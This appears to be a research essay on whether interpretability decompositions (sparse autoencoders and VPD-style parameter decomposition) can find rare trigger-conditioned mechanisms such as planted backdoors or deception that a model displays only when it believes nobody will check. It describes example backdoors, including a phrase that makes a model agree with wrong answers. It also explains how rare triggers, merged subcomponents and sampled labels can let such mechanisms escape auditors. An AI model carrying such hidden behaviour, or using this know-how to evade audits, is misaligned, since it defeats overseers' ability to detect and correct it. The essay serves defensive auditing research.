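# Rare, trigger-conditioned mechanisms under sparsity and minimality penalties

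## Decomposing a network, and mechanisms that wait for a trigger

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. They usually begin by decomposing the network into parts small enough to study one at a time. Most current decomposition methods reward explanations that use few parts on any one input and keep those parts simple. They favor using few parts because a model that can both balance chemical equations and write limericks presumably does not use all of its parts for either task.

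It is less obvious how that reward affects mechanisms that almost never run. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. Another would be a policy of deception that a model follows only in certain circumstances. An auditor would want to find these mechanisms more than most others, but they contribute almost nothing to the averages that decomposition methods optimise.

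### Weights, activations and the sparse autoencoder

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by one or more matrices and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the entries of the matrices, called weights or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are the activations, which differ from input to input and, in a language model, from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a lay account by an interpretability company, likens activations to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its "code". The comparison is loose, but it illustrates a difference that matters for backdoors, where the planted behaviour is always in the weights but appears in the activations only when the trigger has come up.

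A network's ready-made parts, which are its neurons, layers and attention heads (the units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones), are poor units of explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but far too long, and built from pieces that each do several unrelated jobs. A single job may also be spread over many neurons, heads or layers. So researchers train a second model to find better parts.

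The most popular such model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works on activations. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one layer and one token. The SAE has a large dictionary of latents, usually many more than $x$ has entries. Latent $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, of length one, and a non-negative activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input. The SAE rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $b$ is a constant offset, and training minimises the average over the data of

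$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each latent in use. $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction error. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Ideally, each latent represents one recognisable thing, such as a language, a topic or a punctuation habit.

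Braun and colleagues make several criticisms of this family of methods. The reconstructed activations miss much of the original, the latents do not seem to be the one correct set of units, and sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability when pushed far enough. A more basic limit is that an SAE describes the inputs and outputs of the network's computations on some dataset, and leaves the computations themselves to be inferred.

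### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights. Braun and colleagues motivate it with the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that if one mechanism stores this fact, possibly spread over several layers, then a single direction in parameter space (the space in which all the network's weights form one long vector) implements it. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on any input where the network uses the fact, but setting them to zero along it would have no effect on the output for other inputs.

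The current version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four aims, set out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The parts should add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each part should contain as little machinery as possible. Without the fourth aim, the whole network, treated as a single part, would fully satisfy the other three.

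The third aim is strict enough that two parts which push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a fraudulent decomposition that only this requirement rules out. For each input in the dataset, it has a small invented part that happens to give the right output on that input and is declared needed only there. One leftover part makes the sum come out right. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly and uses one part per input, but it is only a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. It fails when some of the supposedly unneeded parts are left switched on, because they interfere. A part that is active on a handful of inputs may therefore be a real mechanism or an artefact of the fit, and an analyst cannot tell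 which from its rarity alone.

In practice VPD does not store each part as a full copy of the network, which would cost too much memory. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top ,$$

where each $U_c V_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix does one thing. It measures how far the incoming activation points along its read direction $V_c$, and adds that amount of its write direction $U_c$ to the result. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, since networks seem to pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has dimensions. Whatever the sum fails to cover goes into the Δ-component, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, so that subcomponents and Δ together always equal the original weights exactly. A mechanism that spans several matrices, or needs more than one read direction, consists of several subcomponents, and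 a separate clustering step can group them afterwards.

VPD trains an auxiliary network alongside the subcomponents to estimate which ones an input needs. For each subcomponent at each token position, this network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there, fully or in part, will not change the output, and a value of 1 means that it cannot be removed at all. The network learns these predictions from the training data because testing every combination of removals directly would take far too many runs.

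For each subcomponent, the training procedure picks a mask $m$ between the prediction $g$ and 1. It then replaces the matrix by $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$ plus a masked share of Δ, runs the altered network, and penalises any difference between its output distribution and the original's. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ stays whole, while one with $g = 0$ can be multiplied by any value from 0 to 1. If $g$ is too low for a subcomponent the network needs, masking can remove too much of it and change the output, and training then raises $g$.

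On its own this arrangement has a useless solution, which is to predict 1 everywhere and never remove anything. A counterweight comes from the importance-minimality loss. Over $N$ token positions, with $c$ running over all the subcomponents in all the matrices, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} |g_c(n)|^p , \qquad p > 0 .$$

The exponent $p$ affects only values of $g$ between 0 and 1, since raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. When every $g$ is exactly 0 or 1, the loss is the average number of subcomponents that the network needs at a position. This equals the sum of the subcomponents' activation frequencies, where a part's activation frequency is the share of token positions on which it is active or needed. VPD also adds a frequency-minimality loss, which penalizes one often-needed subcomponent more than several seldom-needed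 ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed across 24 matrices, about 10,000 remained in use after training, and a typical position needed 205. They met the third aim only in part. When an adversary spends 20 optimisation steps looking for the most damaging permitted masks, the altered model's output differs from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). After 320 steps the divergence is 40.2, compared with roughly 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. A subcomponent's causal importance of 0 can therefore hold up under a moderate adversarial search and still turn out to be wrong under a longer one.

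VPD builds on two earlier methods. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025, with the aims of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. Each of APD's parts was as large as the network itself. It used gradients to estimate each part's influence and kept the $k$ most influential parts active, where the user had to guess $k$ in advance. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size parts with rank-one subcomponents, and the gradient estimates with learned causal importances and random masks. VPD, published in May 2026, added masks chosen by an adversary and the frequency-minimality loss, and was the first of the three that its developers applied to a whole language model. How far VPD scales is disputed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival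 method, reports that on larger models VPD yields uninterpretable parts that work poorly for editing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents another successor, which separates the data into target and non-target batches and penalises importance more heavily on the non-target batches.

### Detectors and payloads

Here, a mechanism is a part of what a network has learned that does one job and is used only on some inputs. It is trigger-conditioned if it affects the output only when a particular token, phrase or context is present.

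*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The trained model answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, as a clean model would, and its behaviour on them does not reveal the trigger phrase. But if the phrase precedes the question about Peru and the user suggests Quito, the model agrees that Quito is the capital.

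Khilar calls the phrase the trigger and the misbehaviour the payload. Inside the network, a slightly different division is more useful, between the trigger detector, which recognises the phrase, and the payload, which produces the behaviour the detector switches on.

There is direct evidence that networks divide the work in this way. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger's tokens, then copied one component's activation from the first run into the second and measured how much of the French came back.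 In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads together assemble the trigger at the last token position. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly label as English. In the last layer, one block of neurons turns the signal into French words and alone accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect.

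So the detector in this model is early and diffuse, while most of the payload is late and concentrated. The payload is also not exclusive to the backdoor, since Kulumba and colleagues found that the final layer handles both the trigger's signal and that of ordinary French text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) similarly places the representation of such triggers between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the model, and finds that some of the heads involved are also used for natural language.

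A "rare mechanism" may therefore be rare only in part. The detector activates as often as the trigger appears, which may be almost never, but the payload may activate considerably more often, because the model uses the same machinery whenever it writes French without the trigger. Any penalty that depends on how often the network needs a part will treat the two halves differently, and a decomposition could isolate one half but fail to separate the other cleanly. Even an SAE latent that fires only on triggered text could belong to either half. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that a highly selective latent may be responding to the trigger's wording or tracking an output language that has already been determined. VPD may also split the mechanism, because its clustering step considers only which subcomponents the network needs at the same token position. A detector that works on the trigger phrase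 and a payload that works several words later would probably land in different clusters, with nothing to link them.

Language switching may be an easy case, since a bilingual model already has most of the payload. Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behaviour requires the model to detect the trigger, pass a signal along and reroute the output. This is plausible, but they infer it from what the task requires, and their measurements cover only one backdoor in one model.

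A token trigger, such as the Latin words or "Quartz ledger:", is a fixed string, so one can list the positions where it occurs, and a detector can in principle work from the tokens' own embeddings in the first few layers. A deceptive policy that depends on context has no such string. For example, a model might answer honestly except when the conversation suggests that nobody will check the result. The evidence for that condition may be spread over several paragraphs and worded in many ways, and recognising it may draw on general abilities that the model also uses for harmless purposes. The payload would be broader too, since deceiving someone about an accounting error takes different words from deceiving them about a test result. The activation frequency is also harder to define without specifying the data, because a condition that is absent from a public text corpus could be common in deployment.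 It is reasonable to expect a deceptive policy to have a detector and a payload, but this is an extrapolation, because all the circuit studies above concern fixed phrases. The detector may well share more of its parts with ordinary computation than the detector of a planted phrase does.

### A model with two mechanisms

It helps to have the smallest possible case at hand. Take a model with two weight matrices, $W^1$ and $W^2$, and two mechanisms. Mechanism $B$ is common and does something ordinary, such as answering the question correctly. Mechanism $A$ is rare, and fires only on a trigger token. Each uses one rank-one piece of each matrix:

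$$W^1 = u_B v_B^\top + u_A v_A^\top , \qquad W^2 = s_B r_B^\top + s_A r_A^\top .$$

The detector of $A$ is $u_A v_A^\top$. Its read direction $v_A$ responds only to the trigger token, and its write direction $u_A$ puts a signal into the activations between the two matrices. The payload, $s_A r_A^\top$, reads that signal and changes the output. Suppose the network needs $B$ at one token position in ten and $A$ at one in 100,000, and never both at once. In a million tokens of text, it then needs $B$ 100,000 times and $A$ ten times.

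This example is useful because we know the right answer. A perfect parameter decomposition would return exactly these four rank-one pieces, and the two that make up $A$ would have causal importance 1 at ten positions and 0 at the other 999,990. A perfect SAE on the activations between the matrices would have one latent along $u_B$ and another along $u_A$.

In practice, a decomposition method can handle $A$ in several ways. It may give $A$ its own part, in which case an analyst who looks up the inputs that activate the part will see the trigger. It may merge $A$ with $B$ into one part, and the analyst, seeing mostly examples of $B$, will name the part after $B$. In an SAE, a more specific latent may absorb some of the work of $A$'s latent, for instance on one wording of the trigger, so that $A$'s latent stays silent where it should fire. The SAE's dictionary may also have no latent along $u_A$,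 which leaves the signal in the reconstruction error. Lastly, $A$ may remain undecomposed. It is still in the weights and still works when the trigger arrives, but it sits in the Δ-component or in a subcomponent that the analyst has dismissed as unused. The detector and the payload can also end up in different places, for example with $u_A v_A^\top$ in Δ and $s_A r_A^\top$ in a part that analysts take for $B$.

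## What the penalties charge for a mechanism that rarely fires

SAEs and parameter decomposition both penalise a part only at the positions where they use it, so a mechanism that rarely fires is rarely penalised. The penalty therefore doesn't single out mechanism $A$ in the example above for removal, even though the network needs it at only ten positions in a million. Rarity still causes problems, but they come from the supply of data and parts and from the optimiser.

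### The gain from one SAE latent

Take a feature that appears with size $m$ at a share $f$ of token positions and is absent everywhere else. Assume that its direction is at right angles to those of the other features present, so that it can be treated alone. If the SAE gives it a latent with activation $z$, the loss at a position where the feature appears is

$$(m - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives $z = m - \lambda/2$. The penalty makes the latent report the feature as slightly smaller than it is, by the same amount whether the feature is rare or common. At this value of $z$ the loss is $\lambda^2/4 + \lambda(m - \lambda/2) = \lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Without a latent, the SAE misses the feature entirely and the loss is $m^2$. The difference between the two is $(m - \lambda/2)^2$, and averaging over all positions multiplies it by $f$:

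$$\text{gain} = f\,(m - \lambda/2)^2 \quad \text{if } m > \lambda/2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The frequency affects the size of the gain but never its sign. With $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent for the common feature ($f = 0.1$) lowers the average loss by 0.324, and a latent for the rare one ($f = 0.00001$) lowers it by 0.0000324. Because the second gain is still positive, an SAE with a spare latent gets a lower average loss by using it on $A$ than by leaving it idle.

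The penalty does discard weak features. If $m$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero even for a feature that is present at every position. This could matter for trigger detectors that are spread across many components. In the language-switching backdoor described earlier, no attention head carried more than about 3 per cent of the trigger's effect, so the signal in one head's output might be too weak for an SAE trained on that output to represent it under the penalty. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations have no $\lambda$, but a latent's activation must still be among the $k$ largest at the positions where it fires. How rarely those positions occur does not affect the ranking.

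### The same sum for subcomponents

In VPD the choice is between a causal importance of 1 and a causal importance of 0. Suppose $A$ needs $k$ subcomponents each time the trigger appears. If VPD sets their causal importance to 0, the masks will partly or wholly remove them and the output will change. Let $D$ be the resulting output error per trigger, weighted as in the training loss and added up over all the output positions it affects. If VPD instead sets their causal importance to 1, the error disappears and it pays the importance-minimality charge, $\beta$ for each subcomponent. Averaged over the data, the first choice costs $fD$ and the second $f\beta k$. Keeping $A$ is therefore worthwhile when

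$$fD > f\beta k , \qquad \text{that is, when } D > \beta k .$$

Once again $f$ cancels, and the penalty is also very small. Bushnaq and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0002 and gave the two reconstruction losses, one with random masks and one with adversarial masks, a weight of 0.5 each. In the two-matrix example $k$ is 2, so keeping $A$ is better if removing it raises the reconstruction loss by more than 0.0004. Suppose that when the trigger is present, the model gives "Quito" a probability of 90 per cent with the mechanism and 1 per cent without it. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is then at least 3.8. A mask that removes only part of the mechanism does less damage, but the damage would have to be several thousand times smaller for dropping $A$ to be better.

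The frequency-minimality loss changes this slightly in the rare mechanism's favour. It adds $0.0001 \times \log_2(1 + n)$ to the penalty for each use of a subcomponent, where $n$ is roughly the number of positions in the training batch that need it. A batch in the main run has 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. If the trigger appears once in a batch, the total penalty for that use is 0.0003 for each of $A$'s subcomponents. Each of $B$'s subcomponents is needed at about 3,277 positions, and its total penalty is nearly 0.0014 per use. Bushnaq and colleagues' final training figures imply an average of about 0.0011. VPD therefore penalises a rare mechanism less per use than a common one, but this alone does not determine whether $A$ gets subcomponents of its own or shares them with $B$.

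### Paying by use and paying by part

The cancellation depends on a design choice. These methods penalise the number of parts used on each input, but not the number of parts in the dictionary. Daniel Filan asked Lee Sharkey, one of the developers of APD, about this in episode 41 of his podcast AXRP. Filan imagined a network that uses mechanisms 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another. APD counts three mechanisms per input, and he asked why one would not minimise the total of six.

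Sharkey first answered that the total number of parts should be small, and that averaging over many inputs would favour shared parts. Filan could not see which term in the training objective would do this, since each input reinforces only the parts it already uses. They settled on a different explanation: training pushes the sets of parts used on two different inputs towards whatever the network really does, and the sets merge if the network uses the same machinery on both. On that account, training does not directly push for fewer parts, which helps rare mechanisms.

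A fixed penalty per part would change the result. If every part added a penalty of $c$ regardless of use, $A$ would be worth keeping only when $f(D - \beta k) > ck$, which fails for small enough $f$ however much damage the mechanism does. The developers justify their losses by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. This gives a reasonable argument for a fixed penalty, because the dictionary also takes bits to write down. Bushnaq and colleagues leave those bits out of the description-length measure they use for clustering, arguing that the dictionary is written down only once and its length becomes negligible on a large enough dataset.

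If a mechanism is rare, the dataset may contain too few appearances of its trigger for the bits saved by describing it to exceed the length of its dictionary entry. Suppose $A$'s two subcomponents sit in the 768-by-3,072 matrices of one neuron layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Writing both subcomponents down takes 7,680 numbers. If the trigger appears 13 times in the data and describing $A$ reduces the KL divergence by 3.8 each time, the total saving is about 72 bits, far less than the 7,680 bits the entry would take even at one bit per number. At a million appearances, the saving is millions of bits and easily exceeds the length of the entry. Minimizing strict description length would thus discard some very rare mechanisms, while the losses in actual use do not, because they omit the length of the dictionary entries.

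Attribution-based decomposition applies the same pay-by-use rule to complexity. Braun and colleagues measure a component's complexity by the ranks of its matrices, added up over the layers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. In their idealised loss, a component that is active on an input costs

$$\alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) + \log_2 C$$

bits, where $P_{c,l}$ is the share of component $c$ in matrix $l$, $C$ is the number of components, and $\alpha$ sets the price of rank relative to the price of naming the component. An inactive component costs nothing. Since rank changes in jumps and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, the working version penalises a smooth substitute computed from the singular values of the matrices, again only in active components.

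Averaged over the data, the penalty on a component's complexity is its rank times its activation frequency. A component of total rank 1,000 that is active at one position in 100,000 incurs a tenth of the penalty of a rank-one component that is active at one position in ten. This helps an auditor because the method can give an elaborate deceptive policy its own component, but the penalty does little to keep that component simple enough to read. VPD fixes the rank of each subcomponent at one, so an elaborate mechanism needs many subcomponents, but they are penalized only when the trigger appears. At 0.0003 per subcomponent and a $D$ of 3.8, the mechanism could use more than 12,000 of them before dropping it would lower the total loss.

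### When frequency stops cancelling

Both derivations rest on four assumptions, any of which can fail: the mechanism is active at least sometimes in the data, the data are unlimited, there are enough parts for everything worth representing, and training finds the best solution.

If the trigger never appears, $f$ is zero, and the losses computed on the data are the same wherever the mechanism ends up. Only the penalty on the size of the Δ-component, which depends on the weights alone, can then affect where it goes. In the AXRP interview, Filan compares a network to a car, and Sharkey responds by discussing its brakes. While the driver is not braking, one could remove the brakes without changing how the car behaves, and only braking shows that they are a separate and necessary part. A record of journeys on which nobody braked would give no reason to count the brakes as a part at all. Filan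 concluded that the method needs inputs covering the whole relevant range, and Sharkey agreed. Sharkey considers some dependence on the data unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs, and he recommends using as broad a distribution as possible. A broad distribution helps with mechanisms that are merely uncommon, but it does little for a planted trigger phrase that the attacker chose because nobody else would write it.

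Frequency also matters when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features worth representing. The best allocation gives the latents to the features with the largest total gains, $f(m - \lambda/2)^2$. Among features of equal size, those are the most frequent ones. For $A$ to outrank a feature that appears 10,000 times as often, its $m - \lambda/2$ would have to be more than 100 times as large. $A$ is then left out despite its positive gain, because the latents all go to features with larger gains. Sharkey recalls that in small test models, APD with the wrong number of components sometimes found reasonable components for some features and none for others, though he did not remember the details.

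The main VPD run does not seem to have been short of subcomponents overall. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend erring towards too many, and say that training works best when the number is within about a factor of two of the true one. They supplied nearly four times as many as remained in use. But they counted a subcomponent as in use only if its mean causal importance was above one in a million, so one that the network needs at one position in ten million would count as dead even if it were perfectly isolated.

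VPD training ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 32,768 tokens, or about 13.1 billion tokens in total. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on 500 million tokens. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse dictionary. Multiplying each token count by a trigger's frequency gives the expected number of times the trigger appeared during training.

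| Trigger frequency | Expected triggers in VPD training | How often a VPD batch has one | Expected triggers in transcoder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴ tokens | about 1.3 million | about three in every batch | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10⁷ tokens | about 1,311 | one batch in about 305 | 50 |
| 1 in 10⁹ tokens | about 13 | one batch in about 30,500 | 0.5 |

A trigger rate of one in 10,000 provides plenty of examples. At one in a billion, VPD must learn two or more subcomponents, and the contexts in which the network needs them, from about 13 examples spread over the whole run. The transcoders would more likely than not get none. These counts are averages, and real phrases tend to cluster, so the trigger could appear ten times in one document and nowhere else.

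The decomposition also uses less data than the model's training did. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model on about 52 billion tokens, four times as many as they used to decompose it. If both runs draw on the same mixture of text, the decomposition data contains about 100 examples of a mechanism that the model learned from 400. It may contain no examples of a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on a separate dataset, however many the fine-tuning used.

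Even where examples exist, gradient descent may make poor use of them. The derivations compare the best achievable losses with and without $A$, but an optimiser that starts without $A$ still has to reach the solution that includes it. With $f$ at one in 100,000 and $D$ at 3.8, missing $A$ entirely adds about 0.00004 to the average error. At the end of VPD training, the error under random masks was still 0.24, some 6,000 times as large. Representing $A$ does lower the error, but by too little to see in the training curves, and almost any improvement to a common mechanism lowers it more.

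Some details of VPD's training make it even harder for a subcomponent to learn a rare mechanism. Once a subcomponent's predicted causal importance has fallen to 0, only one hundredth of the gradient that would raise it again gets through. This small leak is meant to keep subcomponents from dying permanently, and it has hundreds of thousands of batches to revive one that is needed for a common mechanism, but very few chances if the mechanism has only 13 examples. Bushnaq and colleagues also cap the gradient on the subcomponents at each step, which limits how far one surprising batch can move them.

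The adversarial masks also probably help less than their name suggests. During training, the adversary keeps a separate setting for each place in the batch and adjusts it by three small steps per batch. If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 tokens, any given place will contain it about four times in the whole run. The adversary therefore has little chance to learn that removing $A$'s subcomponents there does damage, and most of the pressure to mark them as needed must come from the random masks. VPD may still find rare mechanisms, because its optimiser, a variant of Adam, rescales each parameter's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which can increase the effect of an infrequent gradient. Experiments with known triggers are needed to determine how these effects balance.

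Sharkey hopes that components can be very rare. He suggests using APD to separate what a network has memorised from what it has generalised, and thinks that a single memorised data point might get its own parameter component. The penalty permits this because it counts a component only on inputs that use it, but the memorised point would have to appear often enough during decomposition for the component to be learned.

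### Guesses at how rare deception would be

Where deception falls in the table above is so far a matter of opinion. One commenter on VPD's online announcement suggested that circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught would be only slightly sparse in pretraining, active on closer to one token in 10,000 than one in 10 million. The commenter expected these circuits to be active much more often after post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) if they were driving dangerous deception.

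The commenter worried that if VPD works by finding parts that matter on few tokens, it might fail on the most important circuits because they are useful on so many. One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts that the network needs nearly everywhere, such as two rank-one subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, that capture an attention layer's general tendency to attend to the previous token. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position. In theory, VPD should be able to separate circuits that are sometimes idle, unless they are always active together, because separating them lowers the training loss. The developer was less certain that the optimisation manages this in practice, and did not address the estimate of one in 10,000.

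If that estimate is right, a run the size of Bushnaq and colleagues' would contain more than a million examples, so a lack of data would not be the obstacle. But the estimate is a guess, and it concerns circuits that deal with deceptive characters in general. Stories, news reports and court records often feature people trying not to get caught, so circuits for predicting what such people say would activate regularly. A model that deceives its users only under a particular condition could reuse those circuits as its payload. The detector for that condition would still activate only as often as the condition occurs, and in a planted backdoor the attacker chooses how rare the condition is.

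## When a rare mechanism is merged into a frequent one

A payload that reuses an ordinary mechanism may not get its own part, even when the decomposition has plenty of examples and unused parts, because one part can carry both the ordinary mechanism and the rare one. In parameter decomposition, linear algebra determines when this is possible.

### Two mechanisms in one subcomponent

A subcomponent can hold two mechanisms only if their sum still has rank one. In the two-matrix example, the second matrix is $s_B r_B^\top + s_A r_A^\top$. If $A$ and $B$ differ in both their write directions $s$ and their read directions $r$, this sum has rank two and no single subcomponent can reproduce it. But suppose they write in the same direction, so that $s_A = c\, s_B$ for some number $c$. Then

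$$s_B r_B^\top + s_A r_A^\top = s_B\,(r_B + c\, r_A)^\top ,$$

which is a single rank-one matrix with a combined read direction. On ordinary text the activations contain nothing along $r_A$, so the part responds only to $B$'s signal. When the trigger appears, it responds only to $A$'s. It does both jobs perfectly. Two mechanisms with the same read direction combine in the same way, into one part whose write direction is the sum of theirs.

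A trigger that switches on something the model also does on ordinary text can easily meet this condition. In the last layer of the language-switching model, for example, a subcomponent that writes towards French words could read both the trigger's signal and the signal from ordinary French text. The detector in that model is less likely to be merged this way, because classifiers mostly label its signal as English, so it probably does not lie along the direction ordinary French text uses. Directions in a trained network are rarely exactly parallel. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ differ slightly, the merged subcomponent performs most of $A$'s computation, and the rest has to go into another subcomponent or into Δ.

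If the two mechanisms share a read direction, the merged part writes both outputs whenever it reads anything, so the mechanisms stay distinct only if something later in the network blocks one of the outputs. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a hand-built network that does this without error. It packs many small circuits into the same layers and runs exactly one on each pass. Each layer consists of memory blocks, and a code in the input selects a pair of them. The code puts a large negative bias on every block except the target, so all the others output zero. The data then move back and forth between the two blocks, passing through one layer of the chosen circuit each time.

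Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, where groups of eight circuits share origin or target neurons. If each block is a single neuron, one can picture the circuits as the entries of an eight-by-eight table of weights. Each column of the table is a rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents reproduce all 64 circuits exactly. The code that selects the target resembles a trigger detector because it determines which of several circuits with the same input affects the output.

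### Why importance-minimality leaves them merged

Suppose the network needs $A$ at $n_A$ positions, $B$ at $n_B$ positions, and both at $n_{AB}$ of them. Separate subcomponents for $A$ and $B$ have a causal importance of 1 a total of $n_A + n_B$ times. A merged subcomponent has a causal importance of 1 only $n_A + n_B - n_{AB}$ times, because each position where the network needs both counts once. The importance-minimality loss is therefore never lower for the separate subcomponents. In the running example, $A$ and $B$ never coincide, so the loss counts 100,010 uses per million tokens either way. If they sometimes coincide, the loss is lower for the merged subcomponent. In the ping pong network, the loss gives no reason to prefer 64 subcomponents to eight, although each of the eight does eight jobs.

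The reconstruction losses do not favour separation either. While $A$ and $B$ are merged, $A$'s weights stay in place whenever the network uses $B$. Once they are separate, $A$'s subcomponent has a causal importance of 0 at all of $B$'s positions, and the masks remove it there by random or adversarial amounts. Any slight influence of $A$'s weights on ordinary text then adds to the reconstruction error.

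This property of the loss has the benefit of discouraging spurious splitting. In their earlier paper on stochastic parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that cutting one necessary subcomponent in two raises the loss, since both halves are still necessary. VPD also seems to resist splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. But if VPD leaves extra subcomponents unused, adding more will probably not undo a merger. The analogous failure in SAEs, hedging, arises when the dictionary is too small, whereas VPD can merge two mechanisms even when three quarters of its subcomponents are unused.

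### Signs of merging in real decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of merging in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in several unrelated computations, usually two, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along the read direction or strongly against it. A combined read direction such as $r_B - r_A$ would behave like this. Ordinary text gives a positive reading, which adds the write direction to the activations, while the trigger gives a negative reading, which subtracts it. Later nonlinear functions can process the two as unrelated signals. The observation helped motivate a new penalty, but it appears in a footnote without a count and does not concern planted triggers.

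Their labelling procedure shows how a merger could mislead an auditor. For each subcomponent, they draw up to 30 random examples on which its causal importance exceeds 0.1, and a language model writes a label of about eight words. If $A$ accounts for ten of a merged part's 100,010 uses, the chance that any of the 30 examples contains the trigger is about 0.3 per cent, so the label will describe $B$. The labelling prompt includes a warning that positive and negative activations can correspond to two distinct roles, so an auditor could list a subcomponent's most positive and most negative examples separately. This would expose a trigger whose activation has the opposite sign to the common examples, provided the trigger occurs in the text, but one with the same sign could stay hidden among them.

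Results on a larger model are worse, though harder to interpret. *Weights Read and Write Features* tests VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A language model has to pick the odd one out of five examples, four on which a component fires and one from another component. It is right 20 per cent of the time for VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62 per cent of the time for those of the rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). VPD's score could mean that its components each did several jobs, but it could also mean that the run failed to train well. ASPD's developers ran the comparison.

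ASPD ties each component to a single activation feature, which determines when the component is active. A component can then serve two unrelated contexts only if its feature mixes them. The risk of merging remains, but much of it now comes from the dictionary of features.

### A penalty on frequent use

VPD's remedy for merging is the frequency-minimality loss. Let $S_c = \sum_n |g_c(n)|^p$, summed over the $N$ positions of one training batch. When every causal importance is 0 or 1, $S_c$ is the number of positions that need subcomponent $c$. The loss is

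$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c S_c \log_2(1 + S_c) .$$

The penalty per use rises with the number of uses, so one part that does two jobs is penalized more than two parts that do one job each.

The table gives $S \log_2(1+S)$ for two mechanisms that share a direction but are never needed at the same position. Multiplying these values by VPD's coefficient of 0.0001 and dividing by $N$ converts them into training loss.

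| Uses in the batch | One merged part | Two separate parts | Saving from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 9,967 | 8,969 | 999 |
| 900 and 100 | 9,967 | 9,500 | 468 |
| 1,000 and 10 | 10,081 | 10,002 | 80 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 9,979 | 9,968 | 10 |
| 1,000 and 0 | 9,967 | 9,967 | 0 |

The saving is roughly the number of bits needed to record which of its two jobs the merged part was doing at each use. If the two jobs are equally common, that is one bit per use. If one job comes up only once in a thousand uses, the saving is very small. If the batch contains no trigger, the loss is the same whether or not $A$ has its own part.

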